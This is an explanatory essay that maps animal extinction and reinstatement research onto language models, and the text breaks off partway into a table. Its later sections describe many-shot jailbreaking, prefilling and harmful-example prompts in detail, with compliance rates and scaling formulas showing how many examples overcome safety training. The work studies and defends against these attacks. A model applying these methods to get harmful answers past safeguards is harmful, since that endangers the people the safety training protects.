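Bouton's account builds on his view that extinction gives a cue a second meaning, which he set out in his 2002 review and again in a 2004 review in *Learning & Memory*. The surroundings help determine which meaning the animal retrieves, rather than simply adding to or subtracting from fear.

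The rat learns that a cue means "shock" in a chamber that has itself become dangerous. During extinction it learns that the cue means "no shock". This second meaning depends especially on the surroundings, so the rat retrieves it most easily in the surroundings where it was learned. New shocks make the chamber dangerous again, so the test resembles conditioning more than extinction, and the rat retrieves the meaning "shock" and freezes. Bouton and colleagues therefore treat this kind of reinstatement as a form of renewal in which the chamber stays the same but becomes dangerous again.

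The account also explains the result of the matched control. Suppose the meaning "shock" produces fear of 0.8 and the meaning "no shock" produces none. If the rat retrieves "shock" on one occasion in eight, its average fear is 0.1. If the new danger raises this to one occasion in two, the average rises to 0.4. The weakly trained tone has only one meaning, which produces fear of 0.1, so the new danger cannot raise fear by changing which meaning the rat retrieves. Bouton suggests that the same principle may apply in other cases where new learning interferes with old, including counterconditioning.

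In this theory, an animal's surroundings can include its bodily state. Rats that underwent extinction on a tranquilliser became afraid again when Bouton and others tested them without the drug. Fear may work the same way. Damage to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a brain area linked to anxiety, can abolish reinstatement. If anxiety was part of the original conditioning, a dangerous chamber may restore the cue's old meaning by making the rat anxious again. Bouton and colleagues also raise the possibility that anxiety directly strengthens the response to an extinguished cue, much as fear makes an animal startle more at a sudden noise.

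Passing time can also count as a change of surroundings, which would make spontaneous recovery another kind of renewal. A visual cue that had appeared between extinction trials reduced spontaneous recovery when experimenters showed it again just before the test, presumably because it reminded the rats of extinction. But a change in timing doesn't always produce recovery. Rats whose extinction trials were four minutes apart showed recovery after a 16-minute gap, but rats whose trials were 16 minutes apart showed none after a four-minute gap, although the timing had changed for both groups.

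Renewed fear is also weaker than fear in animals that never had extinction training. Some of the extinction learning may transfer between places, or some of the original learning may be lost, and the idea of two meanings does not predict how much of each to expect. In *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) identify a more basic gap in the theory, which does not specify when an animal will form a second meaning and when it will revise the first.

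### Inferring a hidden cause

Latent-cause theories are meant to fill this gap. In these theories, the animal behaves as if each event came from one of several latent, or hidden, causes and it had to work out which one was active. One cause might produce tones with shocks, and another might produce tones without them. If the animal attributes a tone without a shock to the old cause, it revises what it learned in conditioning, but if it attributes the tone to a new cause, the old learning survives.

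Song and colleagues turned this idea into a model. Before each trial, an old cause receives a weight of

Σ e^(−k × time since each trial it produced) + b,

while a completely new cause receives a fixed weight α. A cause becomes more plausible if it has produced many recent trials, and the constant b prevents an old cause from becoming impossible. The model multiplies these weights by the probability of the observed events under each cause, as Bayes' rule requires. It then adjusts the active cause's tendency to produce tones and shocks by a fixed fraction of the error, much like the Rescorla–Wagner model.

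With the values that Song and colleagues used, a new cause starts with a shock tendency of 0.05, which three pairings of tone and shock raise to about 0.43, 0.66 and 0.79. If the next tone comes without a shock, the probability of that absence is about 0.21 under the old cause and 0.95 under a new one. This difference of more than four times favours inferring a new cause, unless the old one was sufficiently more probable beforehand. If the animal kept the old cause instead, each tone without a shock would reduce that cause's shock tendency by a fifth, to about 0.64 and then 0.51.

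A shock without a tone is evidence for the dangerous cause. At the next test, the animal may find both the dangerous and safe causes plausible. If it considers them equally likely, and the probability of a shock is 0.8 under the dangerous cause and nearly 0 under the safe one, it expects a shock with a probability of about 0.4 and freezes again.

The theory suggests that making shocks gradually rarer could prevent this. Without an abrupt change to mark the start of something new, the animal may keep attributing events to the old cause and revise what it has learned about that cause. Gershman and colleagues tested this prediction in rats. Each rat heard three tones that ended in shock, and 24 hours later heard 24 more in one of three extinction procedures. Under standard extinction, none of the 24 ended in shock. Under gradual extinction, the shocks came at intervals of two, three, four and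 then five trials. The third procedure, "gradual reverse", used the same intervals in the opposite order, so that shocks became more frequent before they stopped. No group received shocks during the last nine tones.

In the reinstatement experiment, the rats received two shocks without a tone the next day, and a test with four tones the day after that. A separate experiment tested spontaneous recovery after 30 days. Song and colleagues simulated both and compared fear at the test with fear at the end of extinction. The pattern was similar in the two experiments:

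| Extinction procedure | Tones that ended in shock | Causes inferred by the model | Change in simulated fear | Change in the rats' fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Two | Rise | Rise |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | One | Fall | Little change |
| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | Two | No overall rise | Rise |

The rats in the gradual group received five more shocks than those in the standard group, yet their fear returned less. The gradual and gradual-reverse groups had schedules that differed on only two trials. Neither a theory that counts shocks nor the original latent-cause model can explain the difference between those two groups. Song and colleagues had to assume that recent trials count for more, and that between sessions animals settle on the single most likely history of causes. They also assumed that older causes become less likely with time, which the model needed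 to produce spontaneous recovery, and that rats tend to repeat their behaviour from the previous trial.

Song and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match these results, and it still predicted too large a reduction in fear in both gradual groups, so the fit is less impressive than the ranking of the three procedures suggests. The data were also noisy, since rats that went through identical standard extinction in the two experiments differed significantly in how much they froze at the end of it. A version of the Rescorla–Wagner model can reproduce the advantage of gradual extinction without hidden causes. In this version, the early shocks keep the animal's attention on the tone rather than the chamber, so the tone loses more of its strength.

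An earlier experiment by Rescorla gave the opposite result, with more fear after gradual extinction than after standard extinction. Song and colleagues suggest that his reminder shocks (0.5 milliamperes, versus 3 in his other experiments) were too weak for the rats to find unpleasant, so he was really measuring the fear that remained soon after extinction. In a human experiment, gradual extinction reduced the return of fear as measured by startle, but not as measured by sweating or by how likely people thought a shock was.

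The model's only observations are tones and shocks, not the surroundings, so it also cannot explain why shocks in an irrelevant chamber fail to bring fear back. A larger model could include the chamber as another observation, but Bouton's matched control, a weakly trained tone, would still need a separate simulation. Fear of an extinguished tone can return because the animal can again attribute the tone to an earlier, dangerous cause, but fear of a weakly trained tone might also increase if the animal attributed the new shocks to that tone's only cause.

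Experiments with weaker shocks suggest that the surroundings affect which kind of learning occurs. After conditioning, researchers can pair the cue with milder shocks instead of omitting shocks altogether. *Unconditional stimulus deflation is stimulus specific* describes earlier work in which this prevented the return of fear of a cue only if the mild shocks were given in the original conditioning chamber. In a different chamber, the rats may have treated the mild shocks as a new situation and learned something separate, leaving the old fear unchanged.

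### Relearning an extinguished fear

How quickly an animal relearns depends partly on what each new pairing of tone and shock reminds it of, so the speed of relearning is not a direct measure of how much of the original memory has survived.

During conditioning, tone-shock pairings usually follow other pairings, and during extinction, tones without shocks follow other tones without shocks. The memory of recent trials can therefore act as part of the surroundings. The first new pairing or two may recreate a situation that resembles conditioning and bring back the tone's old meaning. Ricker and Bouton (1996) found that rapid reacquisition was especially likely after many initial conditioning trials, which give the animal more chances to learn that pairings come in sequence.

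In 1986, however, Bouton reported slow relearning in an experiment that measured fear by how much it suppressed other behaviour. On the retrieval account, relearning can be slow when the surroundings keep reminding the animal of extinction and the new pairings do too little to remind it of conditioning. An animal that relearns slowly might therefore still have the original memory intact.

Bouton and colleagues tested the idea in 2004 by occasionally pairing the cue with the US during extinction. The animals then experienced recent pairings in extinction as well as in conditioning, so a recent pairing should have reminded them less of conditioning. As expected, they relearned more slowly afterwards than animals given ordinary extinction. In later work with rats that pressed a lever for food, occasional pellets during extinction often had the same effect.

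Song and colleagues interpret the slower relearning differently. In their model, occasional pairings make the animal more likely to attribute conditioning and extinction to one cause, so it revises the original association instead of forming a second one. The Rescorla–Wagner model can also explain the result, because occasional shocks stop the chamber from becoming a strong safety signal, so extinction removes more of the tone's strength. In both explanations, relearning is slow because the association is weaker, whereas the retrieval account requires no loss of the original learning.

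Unpaired shocks during extinction reduce renewal and slow the relearning of fear of the original cue. They also slow the learning of fear of a new cue, so at least some of the slower relearning must come from something other than the loss of the old memory. An experimenter who tested only the original cue would miss this and could take the results as evidence that the old association had weakened.

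## Which part of a prompt matches which part of the animal experiment

In the experiments on rats, the tone, the shock and the chamber are separate things, and an experimenter can present one without the others. A prompt is a single piece of text, so it is less obvious which part of it plays the role of the shock. The closest correspondence is as follows:

| Part of the experiment | In the rat | In a language model | Weak point of the match |
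|---|---|---|---|
| CS | A tone that once came before shocks | A harmful request | The tested request may be new to the model |
| US | A shock | Harmful text, such as an answer that complies with a request | The text has no effect without training |
| Response | Freezing | Complying with the request | A compliant answer is itself harmful text |
| Extinction | Tones without shocks | Safety training | The developer trains a refusal in place of the old response |
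| Surroundings | The chamber and its background cues | The rest of the prompt | The re-exposure is part of it |
| Test | The tone again, minutes or days after the shocks | The request at the end of the prompt | No time passes before the test |

Some of these weak points arise because everything a language model receives or produces is text. A model's harmful answer can look just like the harmful text in its prompt, whereas a rat's freezing doesn't resemble a shock. The re-exposure also stays in the prompt while the model answers, as if the experimenter always gave the shocks in the test chamber and then tested the rat without taking it out.

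### Three prompts and three animal procedures

In many-shot prompting, each example contains a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. This pairs the CS with the US again, so it resembles reacquisition rather than reinstatement. A rat that has never feared a tone can also learn to fear it from such pairings, so the return of a response after new pairings is weak evidence that the old learning survived. The match is inexact because the examples usually contain different requests from the one being tested, as if the experimenter paired several similar tones with shock and then tested the rat with another.

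Prefilling the start of a model's answer has no counterpart in the fear experiments, because an experimenter cannot start freezing on a rat's behalf. With lever pressing, the experimenter could place the rat's paw on the lever and see whether the rat kept pressing. A reward can also act as a cue for the response. Anselme and Güntürkün illustrate reinstatement with an animal that has stopped pressing a lever and starts again after a single reward. Unlike a food pellet, however, a prefilled opening is part of the response itself, so the model may complete the answer simply because the rest follows from the opening.

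Harmful examples unrelated to the request are the closest match to presenting the US alone. The tested request appears only at the end, and nothing before it shows how to answer it. If the harmful material includes requests of its own, it is more like a shock that follows a light. The match still holds, because Rescorla and Cunningham found that reinstatement was about as strong when a light signalled the shocks as without the signal.

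### Harmful text is not a shock

A shock, the unconditioned stimulus (US) in the animal experiment, hurts a rat without any training. Harmful text has no comparable effect on an untrained network, whose output is close to random whatever the prompt contains. Any effect the text has on a trained model must come from training, so harmful text used as the US in a prompt is another learned cue.

*ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes a conditioning task with the same limitation. In the learning phase, a particular phrase appears with a user's complaints that the answers are too long. The test phase checks whether the model keeps its answers short in new but related situations. The complaint serves as the US, but it can affect the model only because earlier training taught it to respond to complaints.

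For this reason, harmful text may be more like the feared cue that Halladay and colleagues used as a reminder than like the shock itself. Rescorla and Cunningham's idea of a shared representation could also have a counterpart in a language model, if many harmful requests depended on one internal feature that harmful text activated. But the pain, arousal and adrenaline that may contribute to reinstatement in animals have no obvious equivalent.

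### Refusal as a replacement response

Developers train the model to refuse instead of giving the old response, so safety training is closer to counterconditioning than to extinction. The comparison with reinstatement would be much weaker if the old response did not return after counterconditioning when the unconditioned stimulus (US) was presented alone.

*Reinstatement after counterconditioning* (Brooks, Hale and colleagues, 1995) found that responses can return after counterconditioning in rats. The researchers counted how often a rat put its head into a food cup during a 30-second cue, then subtracted how often it did so in the 30 seconds before the cue. A positive score meant that the rat expected food, and a negative score meant that fear was keeping it away.

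In the main experiment, two groups of 16 rats experienced the cue with shock 15 times and then with food 48 or 72 times. By the end they approached the cup when the cue came on. One group then received six or eight shocks without the cue, and the researchers tested both groups the next day. The group that received no new shocks still approached the cup, but the other group's average score fell below zero, even though the food pairings had outnumbered the shock pairings by at least three to one.

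A third group of 16 had experienced the same cues, shocks and food, but never close together. These rats also received the new shocks, yet visited the cup reliably more during the cue than the rats whose fear had returned. The effect therefore required the earlier pairings of cue and shock. In another experiment, eight shocks restored fear when the rats received them in the test box, but not in a different box. Reinstatement after counterconditioning thus depends on the surroundings much as it does after extinction.

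Brooks and colleagues suggest that the food pairings teach the rat both that the cue no longer predicts shock and that it now predicts food. A reminder could weaken the new response without restoring the old one. Their scale can distinguish this from a return of the old response, because a rat that had only stopped expecting food would score about zero. Similarly, a model that stops refusing might ask a question, change the subject or give a harmless answer instead of complying. A tester should therefore measure compliance as well as the fall in refusals.

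Some evidence suggests that a replacement response leaves more of the old behaviour in place. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared models trained to refuse questions about invented authors with models trained to unlearn the answers. The models trained to refuse stopped giving the answers sooner. But after further training on similarly constructed questions, they regained the answers almost completely within a few steps, while the models trained to unlearn consistently regained less. The further training changed the weights, so this result is comparable to reacquisition and does not show how the two groups would respond to a prompt.

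### An effect that ends with the prompt

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while the text remains in the prompt. The comparable animal experiments are therefore those with an immediate test, such as the one in which Morris and colleagues tested rats two minutes after the rats had left a dangerous chamber.

Pavlov's colleagues could separate disinhibition from more lasting effects by waiting a few minutes. A tester cannot do this with a language model, because waiting does not change the model's state. Neutral text between the re-exposure and the request would provide a kind of delay, but the harmful text would remain in the context and could still affect the response.

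Researchers can copy language models, which is a compensating advantage. A tester can give one copy the re-exposure and an identical copy a neutral prompt. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) borrowed a "yoked" design from experiments on dogs, in which one animal's actions affect what happens to it while its partner receives the same events whatever it does. The researchers gave two copies of a model the same rewards, but the rewards depended on only one copy's answers. That copy later learned a new task faster, so a control from animal research can reveal differences in language models too.

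Further training more closely matches lasting learning in animals. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with four levels of grammar, in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then continued training on text that used only three. The share of expansions that came from the other three soon fell from half to nearly zero at every level. Yet the models' internal representations of those three remained almost unchanged until training had continued for orders of magnitude longer.

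When Luo and colleagues brought the full grammar back before that later change, the models regained the deleted expansions at the three higher levels faster than an untrained network learned them, but more slowly at the lowest level. The researchers attribute the slower recovery to the suppression, which the new training first had to undo. As with Bouton's slow relearning in rats, slow recovery did not mean that the earlier learning was gone.

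### Imitation instead of pairing

A rat learns to freeze at a tone that has been paired with shock. Its freezing does not copy anything it has observed, whereas a model's harmful answers resemble its pretraining text.

This difference provides a simple alternative explanation for the return of harmful answers. Texts tend to be consistent, so a document that contains several harmful answers is likely to contain another, and pretraining rewards a model for using such regularities. Harmful examples in a prompt could therefore make harmful answers more likely in much the same way that French translations make another French translation more likely, without reviving anything that safety training had suppressed.

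In one test, Luo and colleagues gave their models sequences that used deleted expansions almost everywhere, but in which the last token followed the permitted rules. If the deleted expansions in the prompt had revived the old behaviour, the models would have given more probability to forbidden last tokens, and their loss on the permitted ones would have risen. Instead, the loss stayed close to the best possible value for the restricted grammar long after the models had stopped producing the deleted expansions, so the models could still interpret those expansions without going back to producing them.

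This counts against the idea that any reminder of a suppressed behaviour brings it back, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary language. Each expansion in the artificial grammar was chosen independently, so a deleted expansion in one place never made another more likely elsewhere, and the models had no consistency to learn. In natural text, one threat or insult makes another more likely, so a prompt containing some might have a much larger effect.

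### Conditioning within a prompt

A language model can also learn an association and lose it again within one prompt, with its weights fixed throughout. For some models the match with animal learning theory is exact, as shown by Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*. Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier tokens when processing later ones. In designs with "linear" attention, the model keeps a running memory S, a grid of numbers that changes as it reads. One version, DeltaNet, changes the memory by

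ΔS = β × kᵀ(v − kS),

where k encodes the cue, v the outcome and kS the outcome that the memory currently predicts. The number β is a learning rate. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule in another notation.

In simulations of this rule, presenting the cue without the outcome removed 97% of the learned response. Qiao did not test reinstatement, but he proved that the response to an extinguished cue cannot recover if later cues do not overlap with it, whatever outcomes follow them. A US presented with an unrelated cue would therefore not restore the response. Overlapping background cues could extend some of the US's effect to the old cue, but they would extend just as much to an equally similar new cue. This explanation is the same as the addition account, which cannot explain Bouton's matched control.

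Qiao also looked for spontaneous recovery in 60 small trained models and found none. At first, some two-layer models appeared to regain about 8% of the extinguished response. The figure fell to 0.3% once Qiao compared this with the response to a cue that had never appeared and kept the test within the text lengths used in training. The models tended to predict whatever outcome had occurred in the prompt, regardless of the cue. A harmful prompt could have the same effect.

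These results do not show what happens in a large chatbot. The models had one or two layers, and the standard form of attention has no exact equivalent among the conditioning theories. Another difference is that safety training changes the weights, while the extinction here took place in the temporary memory.

### What a shared mechanism would predict

A plausible shared mechanism is the kind of inference in Song and colleagues' theory, where new shocks point to an earlier, dangerous cause. Harmful text might similarly make a language model's output more like that of a source that complies with harmful requests, with the difference that training had already made this source unlikely but not removed it. Such a mechanism would make several predictions:

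| Comparison | Prediction of a shared mechanism | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that lost the behaviour and a naive control | Re-exposure has more effect on the first | Both change equally |
| A suppressed tendency and an equally weak one that was never suppressed | The suppressed tendency increases more | Both increase equally |
| Harmful text and neutral text of the same length | Only the harmful text has a substantial effect | Both have the same effect |
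| Re-exposure in similar and in different surroundings | Similar surroundings produce a larger return | The surroundings make no difference |
| With and without another refused request just before the test | The refusal reduces the return, as in erasure | The refusal has no effect |

The last three comparisons are worth making but cannot distinguish a revival from imitation. A model that only continued the pattern in its prompt would also respond more to harmful text than to neutral text, and more to examples that resembled the test, and a refusal before the test would give it a different pattern to continue. Only the first two show whether the behaviour's history matters. They correspond to Rescorla and Cunningham's neutral light and Bouton's weakly trained cue.

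The choice of control matters because comparing a model with its own past cannot show how much of the returned behaviour the prompt taught from scratch. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that different studies of faster relearning have compared a learner with its own earlier progress, with its learning of other associations, or with models that never saw the material.

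No published study appears to have run the full reinstatement design on a language model, which would mean training a behaviour, suppressing it, presenting the US alone and then testing, with a naive control for comparison. Qiao included conditioning, extinction and a delay, but did not present the US alone. Luo and colleagues trained and suppressed a behaviour and included an untrained network for comparison, but they restored the behaviour by retraining. The evidence on the three kinds of prompt therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

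## Many harmful examples in one prompt

Researchers have measured many-shot prompting in more detail than any other kind of in-context re-exposure. They can add examples to a prompt one at a time and record how the probability of a harmful answer changes, much as psychologists record how an animal's fear grows with new pairings of tone and shock. The resulting curves show both how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start and how quickly examples make it more likely, which a count of refusals cannot separate.

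### From five examples to hundreds

Anthropic published the main study in 2024. It covered Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B, which were all in wide use at the time. These models are now several generations old, so the study's success rates are not a guide to how current models behave.

The researchers tested three kinds of undesirable answer. Some prompts ended in a request for help with something harmful, such as deception or violence. Others ended in a yes-or-no question about personality, where one answer was typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. The rest ended in an ordinary question, but in the examples before it, the answers to similar questions were insults.

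In the researchers' summary, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 and 256 worked consistently. The detailed results for harmful requests, which stop at 205 examples, show a more gradual change. The table gives the percentage of requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
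| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

At 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent or hateful requests, though compliance was rising. Other behaviours returned with fewer examples. About eight made more than half of its answers insulting, and with about 128, all five models gave the psychopathic answer to nearly every personality question. A separate group within the team used its own code to test 128 examples on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests.

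The lowest rates in the table are uncertain. A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 256. Claude 2.0 also graded the answers and agreed with human labels about 98% of the time, so a single harmful answer could easily be a grading error. The researchers also measured the negative log-probability of harmful answers, which is a better measure of such rare behaviour.

### The power law

Anthropic found that the average negative log-probability fell along a predictable curve as the number of examples, n, increased:

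−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

E means the average over many requests. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how steeply it falls, and K is its floor. If K is zero, taking the logarithm of both sides gives log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The height of that line at one example is the intercept, and α is the exponent.

Researchers treat the intercept as a measure of how unlikely the behaviour is before any examples. This is slightly imprecise, because the formula gives an infinite value when n is zero. Anthropic also tried a bounded version, in which 1 + n/n_c replaces n and n_c is another fitted number. This version gives a finite value for a prompt without examples, and it fit the start of the curve better on a test of psychopathic answers.

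A worked example with invented numbers shows why the difference between intercept and exponent matters. Suppose that K is 0 and α is 0.5, and that a tester wants to know when the negative log-probability will reach 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. If C is 10, the value after n examples is 10/√n, which reaches 1 at 100 examples. If safety training doubles C to 20, the value reaches 1 at 400 examples. The table adds two cases in which training lowers the exponent instead:

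| C | α | Probability after one example | Examples needed to reach 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 22,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 in 485 million | 400 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 in 22,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 | No number is enough |

Doubling C makes the harmful answer 22,000 times less likely after one example, but only quadruples the number of examples needed to bring the answer back. Halving the exponent has no effect at one example but multiplies the number needed by 100. A developer who tested only short prompts would see a huge improvement in the second row and none in the third, although the third model would need far more examples before the harmful answer returned. Raising the floor K above 1 would keep the probability below 37% at any prompt length.

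The measure has a weakness when answers are long, because it tracks the exact wording of one answer and grows with that answer's length. For harmful requests, the values were in the hundreds even with many examples. A model can comply in many other wordings, so a value of 400 is compatible with frequent compliance. Because the measure depends on exact wording, the curve may also fall partly because the examples teach the model a style of writing. The yes-or-no personality questions avoid this problem, since each answer is a single word, and they also followed a power law.

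### What safety training changed

Anthropic measured the curve at several stages of safety training. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods raised the intercept without lowering the exponent, so each doubling of the number of examples still reduced the negative log-probability by about the same proportion as before.

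Reinforcement learning can also change how evenly a model spreads probability over possible tokens, which could make any unusual answer look less likely. The researchers tested this by adjusting the setting that controls the spread. The change in spread accounted for only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

The researchers then trained models on the same kind of prompt, with up to ten examples that paired harmless and harmful questions and answers in every combination. The model always had to learn a harmless answer. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept was higher than before, but adding harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely at much the same rate. Reinforcement learning on such prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result. The researchers also found no significant change in K, so their evidence suggests that a long enough prompt would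 still bring the behaviour back.

These prompts resemble the occasional pairings of cue and US that Bouton and colleagues mixed into extinction. In both cases, the learner meets the old pairing again, followed by an event that breaks the pattern, and the behaviour later takes longer to return. The number of pairings an animal needs to relearn the response does not show whether it started from a lower point or learned less from each pairing. The curves for language models do separate these possibilities, and in Anthropic's experiments only the starting point had changed.

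The same experiments also tested harmless answers. Before the supervised training, adding harmless examples to a prompt made further harmless answers more likely. After the training, the curve for harmless answers was nearly flat, because the model had already learned what such answers looked like. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model learns little from the examples in its prompt or that it has already learned what they show.

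Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of harmful behaviour. But in an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted the results well on two harmless tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics.

### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did change the exponent in a later experiment, reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study.

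They trained the model on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained a series of harmful or insulting answers followed by a proper one. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included so the model would keep its other abilities. They then measured the curve with up to 48 examples on four sets of questions, two of them from sources not used in training.

Before training, adding examples of insults to the prompt made further insults steadily more likely, with a slope of −0.013 on logarithmic axes. After training, the slope was 0.001, which is practically flat. The curves for the three sets of harmful questions also flattened, although one still sloped downwards. When the prompt contained 48 examples of insults, two AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the model's answers as appropriate before training and 97% to 100% after it.

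After the training, the model could still learn harmless things from its prompt. It did as well as before on a puzzle with strings of ones and zeros, which it could solve only by working out the rule from examples. Anthropic had suggested that it might be hard to protect a model against harmful examples without damaging in-context learning in general. Ackerman and Panickssery's result is evidence against this, at least for a small model and short prompts.

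Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to training on prompts in a variety of formats, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may also have contributed to the difference between the two studies. Anthropic trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and never tested more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist only prompts of the lengths it was trained on. They acknowledge that the curve might start to fall in longer prompts, which their model could not accept, but note that Anthropic's curves kept the same slope into the hundreds of examples.

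They also tried training the model to predict both the harmful answers in the examples and the proper answer at the end. This flattened the curves remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour. They had expected the method to help the model better distinguish its own words from words a user had attributed to it. The model may instead have already known what the harmful answers looked like, so it had less to learn from the examples, as with harmless answers in Anthropic's experiment. If so, a developer could flatten the curve by teaching the model the harmful behaviour instead of removing it.

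Measurements on more recent frontier models are scarce. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, went from complying with 0% of harmful requests when given no harmful examples to 94% when given five, but its prompts differed from Anthropic's, so the rates are not comparable. No published study appears to have measured the exponent for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, and it is unknown whether newer safety training lowers it.

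### Examples as evidence about the task

The power law describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) instead derived a formula from the assumption that a model behaves as if every text came from one of several tasks, and treats the examples as evidence about which task it is. This is the same kind of inference as in Song and colleagues' theory, where the animal attributes tones and shocks to hidden causes.

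The formula is easiest to derive for two tasks, a harmful one and an ordinary one. Let ρ be the prior, the probability of the harmful task before the model has seen any examples. Let p be the probability of each harmful example under the harmful task, and q its smaller probability under the ordinary task. If the examples are independent, the probability of all n of them is pⁿ under the harmful task and qⁿ under the ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the harmful task are then

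ρ/(1 − ρ) × (p/q)ⁿ.

Each example multiplies the odds by p/q. To find the probability that the next answer is harmful too, we average p and q according to how probable each task now is, which gives

P(next answer harmful) = [ρpⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ⁺¹] / [ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ].

With no examples, this equals ρp + (1 − ρ)q, which is close to q if the prior is tiny. With many examples, it approaches p. Arora and colleagues also multiply n by a fitted number they call efficiency, because some examples are more informative than others. The derivation treats all the examples as identical, although real examples differ.

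In safety training terms, a lower prior makes the harmful task less likely at the start, whereas a change in p or q alters what the model produces within a task and how much each example counts. Suppose that each example is three times likelier under the harmful task, so that p/q = 3, and that the prior is one in a million. The two tasks are equally probable when 3ⁿ reaches a million, which happens after about 13 examples. If training cuts the prior by another factor of a thousand, the model needs only about six more. With these invented numbers, the probability of the harmful task changes as follows:

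| Examples | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.006% |
| 13 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 98% | 4% |
| 19 | 99.9% | 54% |
| 22 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The probability stays low, rises steeply over a few examples and then levels off. The lower prior delays the rise but doesn't make it less steep. Someone who tested the second model with ten examples would see almost none of the behaviour, and might not expect it to dominate by twenty-two examples.

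Under both formulas, a less likely starting point only delays the return, but the length of the delay differs. In the power-law example, doubling the initial negative log-probability quadrupled the number of examples needed. Under the Bayesian formula, lowering the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles its negative logarithm but only doubles the number of examples, from about 13 to about 25.

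*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) combines features of both. In this version, evidence grows with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, so each new example adds less than the one before. If α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling the initial log-odds against the behaviour again quadruples the number of examples needed.

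Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personalities, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. As Anthropic had found, the model adopted each personality as examples accumulated. The change was slow at first and became abrupt when the matching answer had a probability of about one half. They also used activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. In their formula, steering changes only the prior, so the same change happens after fewer or more examples. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities.

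Steering thus moves the curve in roughly the way safety training did in Anthropic's experiments, but without any training. This makes it plausible that safety training mainly changes a prior. The evidence is indirect, because Bigelow and colleagues did not compare a model before and after safety training.

### Suppressing a task in small models

Arora and colleagues made that comparison in small networks that they trained from scratch, where they knew everything the network had learned. The training text came from five artificial sources, each a hidden Markov model, which is a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a symbol at each step. All five sources were equally common in the text, and the priors they recovered from the networks' behaviour were roughly equal too, which suggests that the formula's priors reflect how common each source was in training.

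They then suppressed four of the five sources by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continued the training with text from the favoured source alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of texts, one from the favoured source and one from another, and trained the network to prefer the first. Afterwards, they gave the network examples from a suppressed source to see whether it would return to that source.

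A small amount of SFT sharply lowered the prior of the suppressed sources but barely changed the probabilities within them. The networks could still model those sources accurately, so examples could bring them back. With more SFT, the networks modelled the sources less accurately too, and examples became less effective at restoring the old behaviour. Larger networks needed more training before this happened. The same training can therefore first suppress a behaviour and then remove it.

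DPO had a wider effect, changing the probabilities within all five sources, including the favoured one, which also became less likely. DPO rewards only the difference in probability between the preferred and the rejected text, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected text loses more. A developer who used DPO in safety training could not assume that it had changed only a prior.

The formula also fitted less well with more training. Its typical error was between 3% and 5% of the average probability after the lightest SFT and about 11% after the heaviest, so the estimates of what heavy training did to the network's knowledge are less reliable.

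### How well do the formulas fit?

Arora and colleagues compared their formula with Anthropic's power law, a bounded version of that law, and a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve. The table gives the typical error of each as a percentage of the average probability. The last column covers seven chat models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, on tests of reasoning, personality and harmful requests.

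| Formula | Small networks | Same, predicted from the first 5% of the curve | After SFT | After DPO | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
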